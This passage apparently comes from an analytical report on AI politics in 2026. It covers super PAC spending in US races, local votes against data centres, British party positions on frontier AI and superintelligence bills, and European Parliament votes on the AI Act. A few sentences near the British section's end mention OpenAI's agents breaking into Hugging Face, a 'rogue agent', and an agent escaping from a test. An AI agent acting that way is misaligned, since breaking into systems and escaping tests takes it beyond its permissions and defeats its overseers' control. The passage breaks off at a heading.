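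The figure in the last row is much larger than the two above it combined. Late spending explains some of the difference. The rest probably went to things that the narrower counts leave out, such as Leading the Future's $2 million of ads in the Florida governor's race, or the $3 million that Public First gave to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than either network.

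### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future borrowed its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. His defeat was also a warning to other politicians. Leading the Future chose to use the same strategy against Alex Bores.

Bores, a computer scientist and member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so Democratic that the primary would in effect choose its next representative. Bores called for independent safety tests of frontier models and a possible kill switch. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier companies,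 and paying the money to the public as compensation for lost jobs.

An early advertisement against Bores said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Others attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir and taking donations from its employees, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was himself a donor to Leading the Future. The Palantir advertisements may have lost Bores votes, but other candidates could not conclude from them that regulating AI is unpopular.

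Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* counted over $19 million from groups on his side:

- more than $13 million from Jobs and Democracy;
- $3.3 million from You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funded;
- $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, whose backers included AI workers.

These add up to the $27 million that most reports give for the race. The Intercept's lower figure of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks.

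On 23 June, Bores lost to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher by about 39% to 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11%.

The attacks may have helped Bores. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that he had gained support after being attacked. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% in November, when Leading the Future joined the race, to 31% on the eve of the primary. But Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, as the other candidates' chances fell. Bores's allies also spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, so the odds cannot show what effect the attacks had on their own.

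Lasher had other advantages, including endorsements from Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, both of whom he had worked for. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent. Lasher represented the West Side in the Assembly and Bores the East Side, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*, so each had a local following. Lasher also supported a national moratorium on data centre construction, and promised in his victory speech to take no cues from either AI company. Voters who wanted stricter AI rules could reasonably have chosen either man.

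Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that politicians no longer seemed very afraid of it. Calvin is an opponent, but the donors' behaviour supports his view. Brockman cancelled his second gift after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

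### What the win rates leave out

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won (85%), as did 10 of the 17 that Public First backed (59%). NDTV Profit published these counts while two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided. Public First's winners included Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination.

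These rates are weak evidence of which network had more influence. Suppose candidates win 95% of the time in safe seats and 45% of the time in close ones, and donations make no difference. A network that backed 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in close ones could expect about 42 wins, while one that backed 5 in safe seats and 12 in close ones could expect about 10. The two networks could therefore have had almost exactly these results without influencing any race.

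Leading the Future favoured safe seats. In Senate primaries it backed Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners Trump had already endorsed, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported. The Intercept found that only 31% of its general election spending up to 26 October went to competitive races, mainly to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and a closely linked committee spent a total of $4.8 million on her, but she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Most of the network's other candidates in competitive races also lost, according to a WIRED report that Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* summarised.

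Money can still matter in a safe seat, because the primary decides who holds it. Leading the Future spent over $1 million helping Melissa Bean beat several Democrats to her left in Illinois. Public First spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a progressive challenger in North Carolina. A fairer comparison would use only contested primaries and account for how each candidate was polling before the spending began.

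A network also needs the candidates it helps elect to support its policies. Both networks bought advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Leading the Future also backed Jay Obernolte, who went on to introduce the FRONTIER Act. The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly, so voters who liked it were not endorsing a position on AI.

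### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in 44 of 47 places opposed data centres, with one place in favour and two still counting, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. The exception was Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people in North Dakota, which rejected a requirement for public hearings before officials approve large industrial projects. Many reports after the election used an earlier count, in which 33 of 45 measures to restrict data centres had passed, but only one of the other 12 had failed. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* explained that the count dated from the early hours of Wednesday, when six more measures were on course to pass and five places had reported no votes.

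Ohio had 21 of the measures, more than any other state. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists them, and they vary a good deal:

- Trenton banned data centres above 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour. Several other cities chose the same limit.
- Hubbard banned all data centres, with 76% in favour.
- Grove City will hold a citywide vote on any very large development, a measure that passed with only 54.6%.
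- Perry will make developers who want tax breaks post a bond to back up their promises about jobs and revenue.
- Piqua removed three city commissioners, and Urbana removed its mayor.

Residents told WVXU that they worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy about the projects. Few people anywhere seem to oppose data centres because of what frontier models might do. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults to explain their opposition in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. The measures are therefore strong evidence that people don't want these buildings nearby, but only weak evidence that they want AI development to slow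 down.

The places that voted were not a random sample, since measures usually get onto the ballot where residents are already angry. The votes will do little to stop current construction, because most projects with permits will go ahead.

### Did AI decide any races?

Several people on both sides of the argument think AI contributed to the Republicans' defeat. Bores called an alliance with the worst of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, as saying that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Her view carries more weight than Bores's because she had less reason to want it to be true.

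But Republicans could have expected to lose seats even without AI. The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, and it usually loses more when the president is unpopular. Voters in exit polls put the cost of living and corruption well ahead of data centres. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours light regulation, cites an October poll in which under 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Democrats also won in places where data centres were not the main issue. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Graham with a technology platform that included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

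The effects of prices and data centres on voters are hard to separate, since some voters may blame data centres for higher power bills. Partly for this reason, Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warned in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) against attributing candidates' defeats directly to data centres.

The August survey offers some support for an effect. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But their article does not mention adjusting for approval of Trump. An independent who came to dislike him might have turned against both his party and the data centres he promotes, without either change causing the other.

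Texas is an ambiguous case. If voters cared mostly about data centres, Governor Greg Abbott's pause on permits should have helped him, yet he lost to Gina Hinojosa. But voters may not have believed that the pause was real. Hinojosa told them it existed "in name only" (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits.

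Ohio's Senate race is the most plausible example of one that AI tipped. Sherrod Brown, who had lost in 2024, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. If about one voter in 40 had switched from Brown to Husted, the race would have been a tie. An issue can move that many people even if hardly anyone ranks it first. Earlier in the year, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around Husted's neck.

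Researchers could test this by comparing precinct results near proposed data centres with results from places that had similar incomes, voting histories and power prices but no proposal, to see whether Republicans lost more ground near the proposed sites. They could also check whether Husted did worse there than other Republicans on the same ballot, which would help to separate anger at him from anger at Trump. Surveys that interviewed the same people several times during 2026 would show whether voters turned against data centres before or after they turned against Republicans.

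## Where do the British parties stand?

Like the United States, Britain has no national law on frontier AI. Labour promised one before it won the 2024 general election but has never introduced it. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July 2026, warns that people may lose control of AI, but he wants an international agreement before he writes a British law. Reform UK talks mostly about removing rules, while the leader of Restore Britain wants a pause.

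### Sunak's summit

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024, took the dangers of frontier AI seriously earlier than most leaders. By June 2023 he wanted Britain to host a global AI watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Boyd-Wallis in *We can’t base artificial intelligence laws off of the risks*. That November he held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed that AI could do catastrophic harm. He also founded the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

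Sunak declined to legislate because he thought governments should not rush to write laws about something they did not yet understand. His government's white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for banks. They were to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). This approach works for a bank that uses AI to assess loans, but it leaves a gap for frontier AI, since no regulator is responsible for a model that a company is still training and nobody yet uses. In Boyd-Wallis's research, only 6% of MPs thought the existing regulators had the skills to govern AI.

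### What happened to Labour's bill?

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The promise was narrow and did not mention a slowdown.

In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, based on recommendations by the venture capitalist Matt Clifford. The plan focused on growth and included special zones for data centres and more computing power for researchers. The next month Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The government also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, delayed its AI bill indefinitely.

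Ministers never gave a single reason for the delay, and there are several plausible ones.

- **Growth.** The Labour writer in LabourList blamed "competing priorities". A government that had promised growth had little reason to start by restricting the industry it was courting.
- **America.** Labour changed course within weeks of Trump's return to office and in the same month that Vance attacked AI regulation in Paris. The timing suggests that ministers did not want to annoy him, though it does not prove it.
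- **Copyright.** In 2025 the two houses of Parliament repeatedly sent a data bill back to each other because they disagreed about AI companies' use of copyrighted work. An AI bill would probably have reopened that fight.
- **Scope.** The government described the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to evidence published by UK Parliament. The witness complained that such a bill would do little about systems like ChatGPT. Widening it to satisfy such critics would have taken longer and made more enemies.

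Labour has arrived at roughly the position the Conservatives held in 2023. By December 2025 the delay had become closer to a policy, and the science department insisted that AI was already regulated, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In February 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute complemented existing regulators by giving them a deeper understanding of new models, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

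Labour ministers also rejected a pause. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said it would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". Campaigners replied in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that they wanted an international agreement and had never asked Britain to stop alone. Kendall's argument works against a pause by Britain alone but doesn't address an international one.

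### Burnham's government

Burnham reorganised the government's AI work as soon as he took office in July 2026. He abolished the science department and moved the AI Security Institute into his own office, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*. He also gave Narayan, now the AI minister, a seat in the cabinet. But the new taskforce that would deliver his AI agenda had a remit to "transform public services and unlock growth", according to the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The government's AI policy update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill.

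Burnham's tone changed over the autumn. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that in late September Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement. Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham also said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman (2026) in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

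On 30 November he went much further when he spoke to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was at a "tipping point" and that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He relied on advice from the AI Security Institute, which thought that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them but said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress.

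Burnham also faced a more immediate problem, as hackers had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. He said they had used AI tools. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those attacks are evidence of misuse, a separate danger from losing control of AI.

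Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

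None of these limits how fast capabilities may grow, so Burnham's position falls short of pacing on the six-stance scale, even though he fears much the same thing as Amodei. The guardrails would become binding only if the G20 countries wrote them into law, and he has not said that they would have to.

Asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, he said that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He set no timetable. He hopes to sign the compact at the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027, almost a year after his warning, but accepted that governments might have to act sooner. In the meantime, he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The government has added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defence, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

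### Is superintelligence already banned?

Narayan gave a very different reason for having no bill. At Labour's autumn conference, he claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he said that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

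The legal part of Narayan's claim is wrong. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on its own material or on material it has licensed. One that copies without a licence risks being sued by the owners, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime. The courts have hardly tested such lawsuits. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI for training on its photographs, it had to drop that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

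The physical part is true for now, but if the government's growth plan succeeds in attracting large data centres, it will remove the obstacle that Narayan is counting on. A shortage of electricity is also a poor substitute for a law, because it stops useful models just as well as dangerous ones.

Burnham and Narayan agree that there should be no bill yet, but their reasons conflict. If Britain has already dealt with superintelligence, it is hard to see why the prime minister should need new guardrails at home. In September, however, officials said they were exploring whether the biggest risks needed "further targeted interventions".

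Politicians also disagree about which risks a bill should cover. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes MPs and peers from several parties, called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to each system's risk, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. Such a law would cover a biased hiring program as well as a frontier model. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* noted that the government missed its deadline to reply. On 20 November the government again stressed the role of existing regulators. The committee's approach would protect more people from harms that already happen, but the narrower law Labour promised in 2024 would be quicker to write and restrict far fewer companies.

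### The letter from MPs and peers

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, about one in 20 members of Parliament's two houses, asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. Their letter, described in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), asked the government to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel and to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement by building "a coalition of the willing to tackle this national and international security threat".

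The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party (SNP), among others. They included John McDonnell of Labour, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and the Liberal Democrat peer Floella Benjamin. Two peers from outside those parties also signed: Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Fifteen of the signatories were former ministers. Their knowledge of how governments handle security threats gives their views some weight, but they no longer have to fund policies or deal with allies who object to them.

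ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published the letter and also drafted Sobel's bill. It had been recruiting parliamentarians since December 2024 with about three full-time policy advisers. In sixteen months they persuaded 125 to sign a milder statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis that recommends giving the group more money. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* called superintelligence a threat to national security and asked Labour to deliver the binding regulation it had promised, but didn't demand a ban. Parliamentarians who signed only the statement don't necessarily reject a ban, since ControlAI may have had less time to collect signatures for the letter, but it would be a mistake to count them all as supporters of Sobel's bill.

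Sobel's bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. It defines superintelligence by the damage it could do, unlike the Sanders–Casar bill in Congress, which relies partly on comparisons with human performance. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, under which a system would count if it could seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities.

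This definition avoids arguments about how many tasks an AI must do better than people, but it may be too broad. A model that is very good at hacking could stop a government department from doing its job, so a court might decide that it is already superintelligence, although most people would call it a dangerous hacking tool. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", which are things that could help someone build superintelligence. The reach of this power would depend on which precursors ministers chose to list, and a long list could include ordinary chips and data centres.

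The government called the bill the wrong approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. Such bills rarely pass unless the government gives them parliamentary time. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to go much further without government support.

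Burnham took up something like the letter's second request. His government now talks of its own "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The phrase may not come from the letter, since British officials also use it for the countries that support Ukraine. The government is seeking safeguards and has not proposed a ban.

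Other Labour politicians have also put pressure on Burnham. The MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in "the unsafe development of super intelligence". In February the Labour peer Philip Hunt argued for a British-led moratorium (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). Some Labour members want a ban or a pause, and the party's manifesto promised binding rules, but the government has introduced none of these.

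### The other parties

Evidence about the other parties is uneven. Some of it comes from a spokesperson this autumn, some from years ago.

| Party | Evidence | Closest stance |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | The white paper of March 2023 | Existing regulators, as of 2023; now unclear |
| Reform UK | Robert Jenrick's speech, 1 December 2026 | Accelerate |
| Liberal Democrats | Tim Clement-Jones's amendment, September 2026 | Binding rules |
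| Scottish National Party | MPs' calls for stronger regulation, June 2023 | Binding rules, as of 2023 |
| Green Party | None on pace | Unclear |
| Restore Britain | Rupert Lowe's call, 30 November 2026 | Pause |

**Conservatives.** The party's last clear policy is the one it followed in government. Some senior figures have since called for stronger regulation, though none of them speaks for the current leadership. Jonathan Berry, who was Sunak's AI minister, wants binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, including tests and off switches. John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary, supports ControlAI's statement. In 2025 Sunak sought official approval for a paid post advising Anthropic (ACOBA, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, 2025).

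**Reform UK.** Robert Jenrick, the party's finance spokesman, promised on 1 December that Reform would repeal 25 EU rules Britain kept after Brexit as soon as it takes office. These include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data. Moise (2026), in *Reform UK anunță eliminarea a 25 de reguli UE*, reported that Jenrick presented AI as a matter of jobs and growth, saying that it would create or destroy the jobs of the next 20 years and that European rules could hold British companies back. He also regretted that Britain had let DeepMind go for almost nothing. Repealing GDPR would make it easier to train models on personal data but would not directly affect safety testing, which GDPR does not require.

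Danny Kruger, a Reform MP, wrote a more thoughtful essay about AI, which the pro-Reform commentator Gawain Towler summarised in July in *The Question the Machine Asks*. Kruger accepts that American companies will dominate AI for our lifetimes. He wants Britain to become indispensable to them, with data centres and more gas, nuclear and renewable power to run them. He ends with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, from which Towler concludes that people should refuse any machine that will not serve them. A party that believed this could support a ban on superintelligence, but Jenrick's speech suggests that Reform's economic policy is moving away from that position.

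**Liberal Democrats.** Lord Clement-Jones, who has long spoken for the party on technology in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. The amendment would not slow development in normal times. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says that the party's leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham at prime minister's questions in September about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute.

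**Scottish National Party and Greens.** Boyd-Wallis reported in 2023 that SNP MPs wanted stronger regulation. At least one SNP politician signed the September letter. The signatory must have been an MP, because the party refuses seats in the Lords, but an individual signature does not make a ban party policy. The Greens' position on the pace of frontier AI is unclear.

**Restore Britain.** The MP Rupert Lowe launched this party in February 2026 after Reform expelled him, according to LifeSiteNews' *Restore Britain party spokesman says mass immigration is ‘anti-Christian’*. On 30 November, the day Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee, Lowe called for an internationally coordinated pause. This went further than Burnham, Davey or Jenrick, and shows that support for a pause in Britain does not come only from the left. But Britain would not have to do anything until other countries agreed, so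 a small party risks little by proposing a coordinated pause. Musk, whose company would also have to pause, promoted the party's launch video.

### Why legislate with so few developers?

Britain cannot match the computing power of the United States or China, and its industrial electricity costs three times as much as America's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. As what diplomats call a middle power, Britain has some influence, but the main decisions happen elsewhere.

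This gives ministers three reasons to hold back. First, a British ban would not stop an American company from building the same model in Texas. When the government rejected Clement-Jones's proposal, a spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", because other countries could still develop or misuse the models (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)). Second, ministers worry about losing access to the most capable systems. The Carnegie Endowment thought it unclear on what terms Britain would get them, and a company that dislikes a British law could delay its products there. Third, the AI Security Institute depends on companies' goodwill to test models early, and the report about Anthropic suggests that companies can already withdraw that goodwill.

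But the last point can also support a law. If companies can refuse tests, the institute is least useful for the models that cause the most concern. A country with few developers also has less to lose from restricting them. If Narayan is right that nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose almost nothing by banning it. For the same reason, a ban would achieve little directly, but it might make British diplomats more convincing when they asked other countries to do the same.

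Sobel argues that distance would not protect Britain from a superintelligence built elsewhere. He wrote for PoliticsHome that superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. If he is right, Britain has as strong an interest in stopping it as America does, without the profits that make America reluctant. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence research institute, argued that Britain is also unusually well placed to lead. Britain does have expertise, and its AI Security Institute has eight times the budget of the American government's equivalent, which gets about $10 million a year.

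Expertise helps persuade undecided countries, but Trump has already dismissed the need for international guardrails. The G20 normally works by consensus, so he could block the compact or reduce it to a few vague sentences. A smaller coalition could go ahead without him, but it would leave out the country where most frontier developers work.

### What could British law change?

The easiest option for Parliament would be to set conditions for selling a model in Britain. It could require developers to let the AI Security Institute test a model before British customers get it, which would turn today's voluntary arrangement into a duty. American companies would have to comply or give up British sales. The EU already applies its rules to foreign companies in this way. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so companies would be more likely to stop selling there if a rule were demanding.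 They would probably accept rules close to those they already follow in Europe or California.

A sales condition would not cover a model that a company uses only to build its next one. Parliament would have to regulate development itself to cover such a model, and could do so only for work with some connection to Britain. Such a law might cover DeepMind's London researchers even if the company trained its models abroad, but DeepMind could move some of those researchers out of Britain.

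An emergency power would help in fewer cases than its supporters hope. Officials could order a British data centre to stop running a rogue agent, or cut off British customers who were using a model for attacks. Blocking British access to the model would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because the agents were not customers and did not need permission. The government is right about this limit, but a power that works only in Britain could still protect British hospitals.

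The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government does intend to pass, deals mainly with the victims of attacks. It would make providers of essential services such as energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres. Ministers will review whether it should cover government services. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address AI, although ministers could use it to add some requirements later. The bill itself would create no new duty for a developer to tell the British government that its agent had escaped from a test, unless the developer also ran one of the services the bill covers.

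Burnham's plan gets its first test at the G20 meeting in Miami in December. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the meeting. British ministers could write those standards into domestic law even if the G20 rejected them, but so far they have not said they would.

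## Where do parties in the European Union stand?

Unlike the United States and Britain, the European Union (EU) has a binding law on frontier AI. European parties therefore argue mostly about how strictly and how soon to apply it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has also backed pacing frontier AI development, but she wants companies to do it voluntarily.

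Most members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in groups with members of similar parties from other countries, but about 30 belong to no group. The seat numbers below are rounded to the nearest five.

| Group | Politics | Seats | French party | German party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | Left | 45 | France Unbowed | The Left |
| Greens | Green | 55 | The Ecologists | Greens |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 135 | Socialists | Social Democrats |
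| Renew | Liberal | 75 | Emmanuel Macron's Renaissance | Free Democrats |
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right | 190 | The Republicans | Christian Democrats |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | National conservative | 80 | No major party | No major party |
| Patriots for Europe | Nationalist | 85 | National Rally | No major party |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Far right | 25 | No major party | Alternative for Germany (AfD) |

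### What the AI Act asks of frontier developers

Most of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates uses of AI. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or helping the police. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are strictest for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU.

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk. It can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient, whereas the FRONTIER Act would only allow officials to raise its threshold.

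The developer of such a model must:

- test it, including by attacking it to find its flaws;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model from theft and hacking.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

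The act doesn't limit how fast capabilities may grow. A developer that meets its duties can train the largest model it can afford, then start on the next one without a waiting period. The duties apply mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, so a model that an American company uses only to build its successor might never fall under the act. The act fits the stance of binding rules without a slowdown on the six-stance scale.

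### Who voted to delay the law?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act in a package called the digital omnibus. The main change was to delay the duties for high-risk uses. The new date for most of these uses is 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices it is 2 August 2028.

| Date | What MEPs voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
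|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | The AI Act | 523 | 46 | 49 |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament's opening position on the omnibus | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 16 June 2026 | The final omnibus | 423 | 57 | 174 |
| 12 November 2026 | A resolution on AI and democracy | 405 | 133 | 60 |

InfoCom's *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο* (2026) gives the vote totals for March 2026, and Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives those for June. The totals don't show how each group voted, but seat counts rule out some majorities. In March 2024 the EPP, Socialists, Renew and Greens had about 490 seats combined. Even if all their members voted for the AI Act, more than 30 votes must have come from other members.

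The EPP sometimes passes laws with the three groups to its right instead of its traditional partners in the centre, the Socialists and Renew. The final omnibus, which included the delay, received 423 votes. Neither alliance could have supplied all of them, since the EPP and the three groups to its right have about 380 seats, and the EPP, Socialists and Renew have about 400.

Support for the omnibus fell by almost 150 votes between March and June, while abstentions rose by about the same number. The 174 abstainers almost certainly came from more than one group, because only the EPP has that many members and one of its own, Arba Kokalari, was steering the bill. They may have abstained for opposite reasons. Members on the left could have considered the final deal too generous to industry because it exempted machinery from overlapping AI rules, while members on the right might have wanted deeper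 cuts.

Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, argued for the delay on grounds of competitiveness. She said Europe should make AI easier to use and "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products", according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications*. In the June debate, three months before Amodei's essay, she told entrepreneurs that MEPs were pressing the "pause" button on the AI Act, as 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект* reported.

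Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew who steered the bill with her, gave a more modest reason. He wanted to give companies legal certainty while keeping the act's structure, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). The Commission had missed its own February deadline to explain which systems count as high-risk, so companies would have had to obey rules whose details were missing. This gap is a good reason for some delay, whatever one thinks of AI. The omnibus also banned AI tools that create sexual images of real people without their consent, which gave members who care most about fundamental rights a reason to vote for it.

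Critics attacked the deal from both directions. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, accused the Commission of teaming up with the technology industry to deregulate. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that Brussels had only bought itself time.

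The omnibus gave companies that sell hiring software 16 more months to comply, but it left the testing and reporting duties for systemic-risk models in place, so OpenAI got no extra time to test its next frontier model. A vote for the delay is therefore weak evidence that an MEP wants frontier AI to develop faster. Both votes also came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Left and right, or for and against the EU?

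On AI, left-wing and right-wing MEPs may disagree about regulating business, while supporters and opponents of the EU may disagree about whether Brussels should be the regulator. In *Democratic Politics in the European Parliament* (2007), Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland analysed the Parliament's recorded votes from 1979 to 2004. They found that the left-right division explained most voting and that attitudes to European integration mattered less. Their data end long before the AI Act, so votes on AI may not fit this pattern.

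In the November resolution, MEPs asked for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. They also wanted new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a unit in the Parliament to study AI, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. A nationalist who voted for fewer rules in June would have had reason to oppose more European powers in November. That could explain why more than twice as many members opposed the resolution as had opposed the omnibus. Researchers could check this by comparing how the same members voted on both days.

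### Von der Leyen backs pacing

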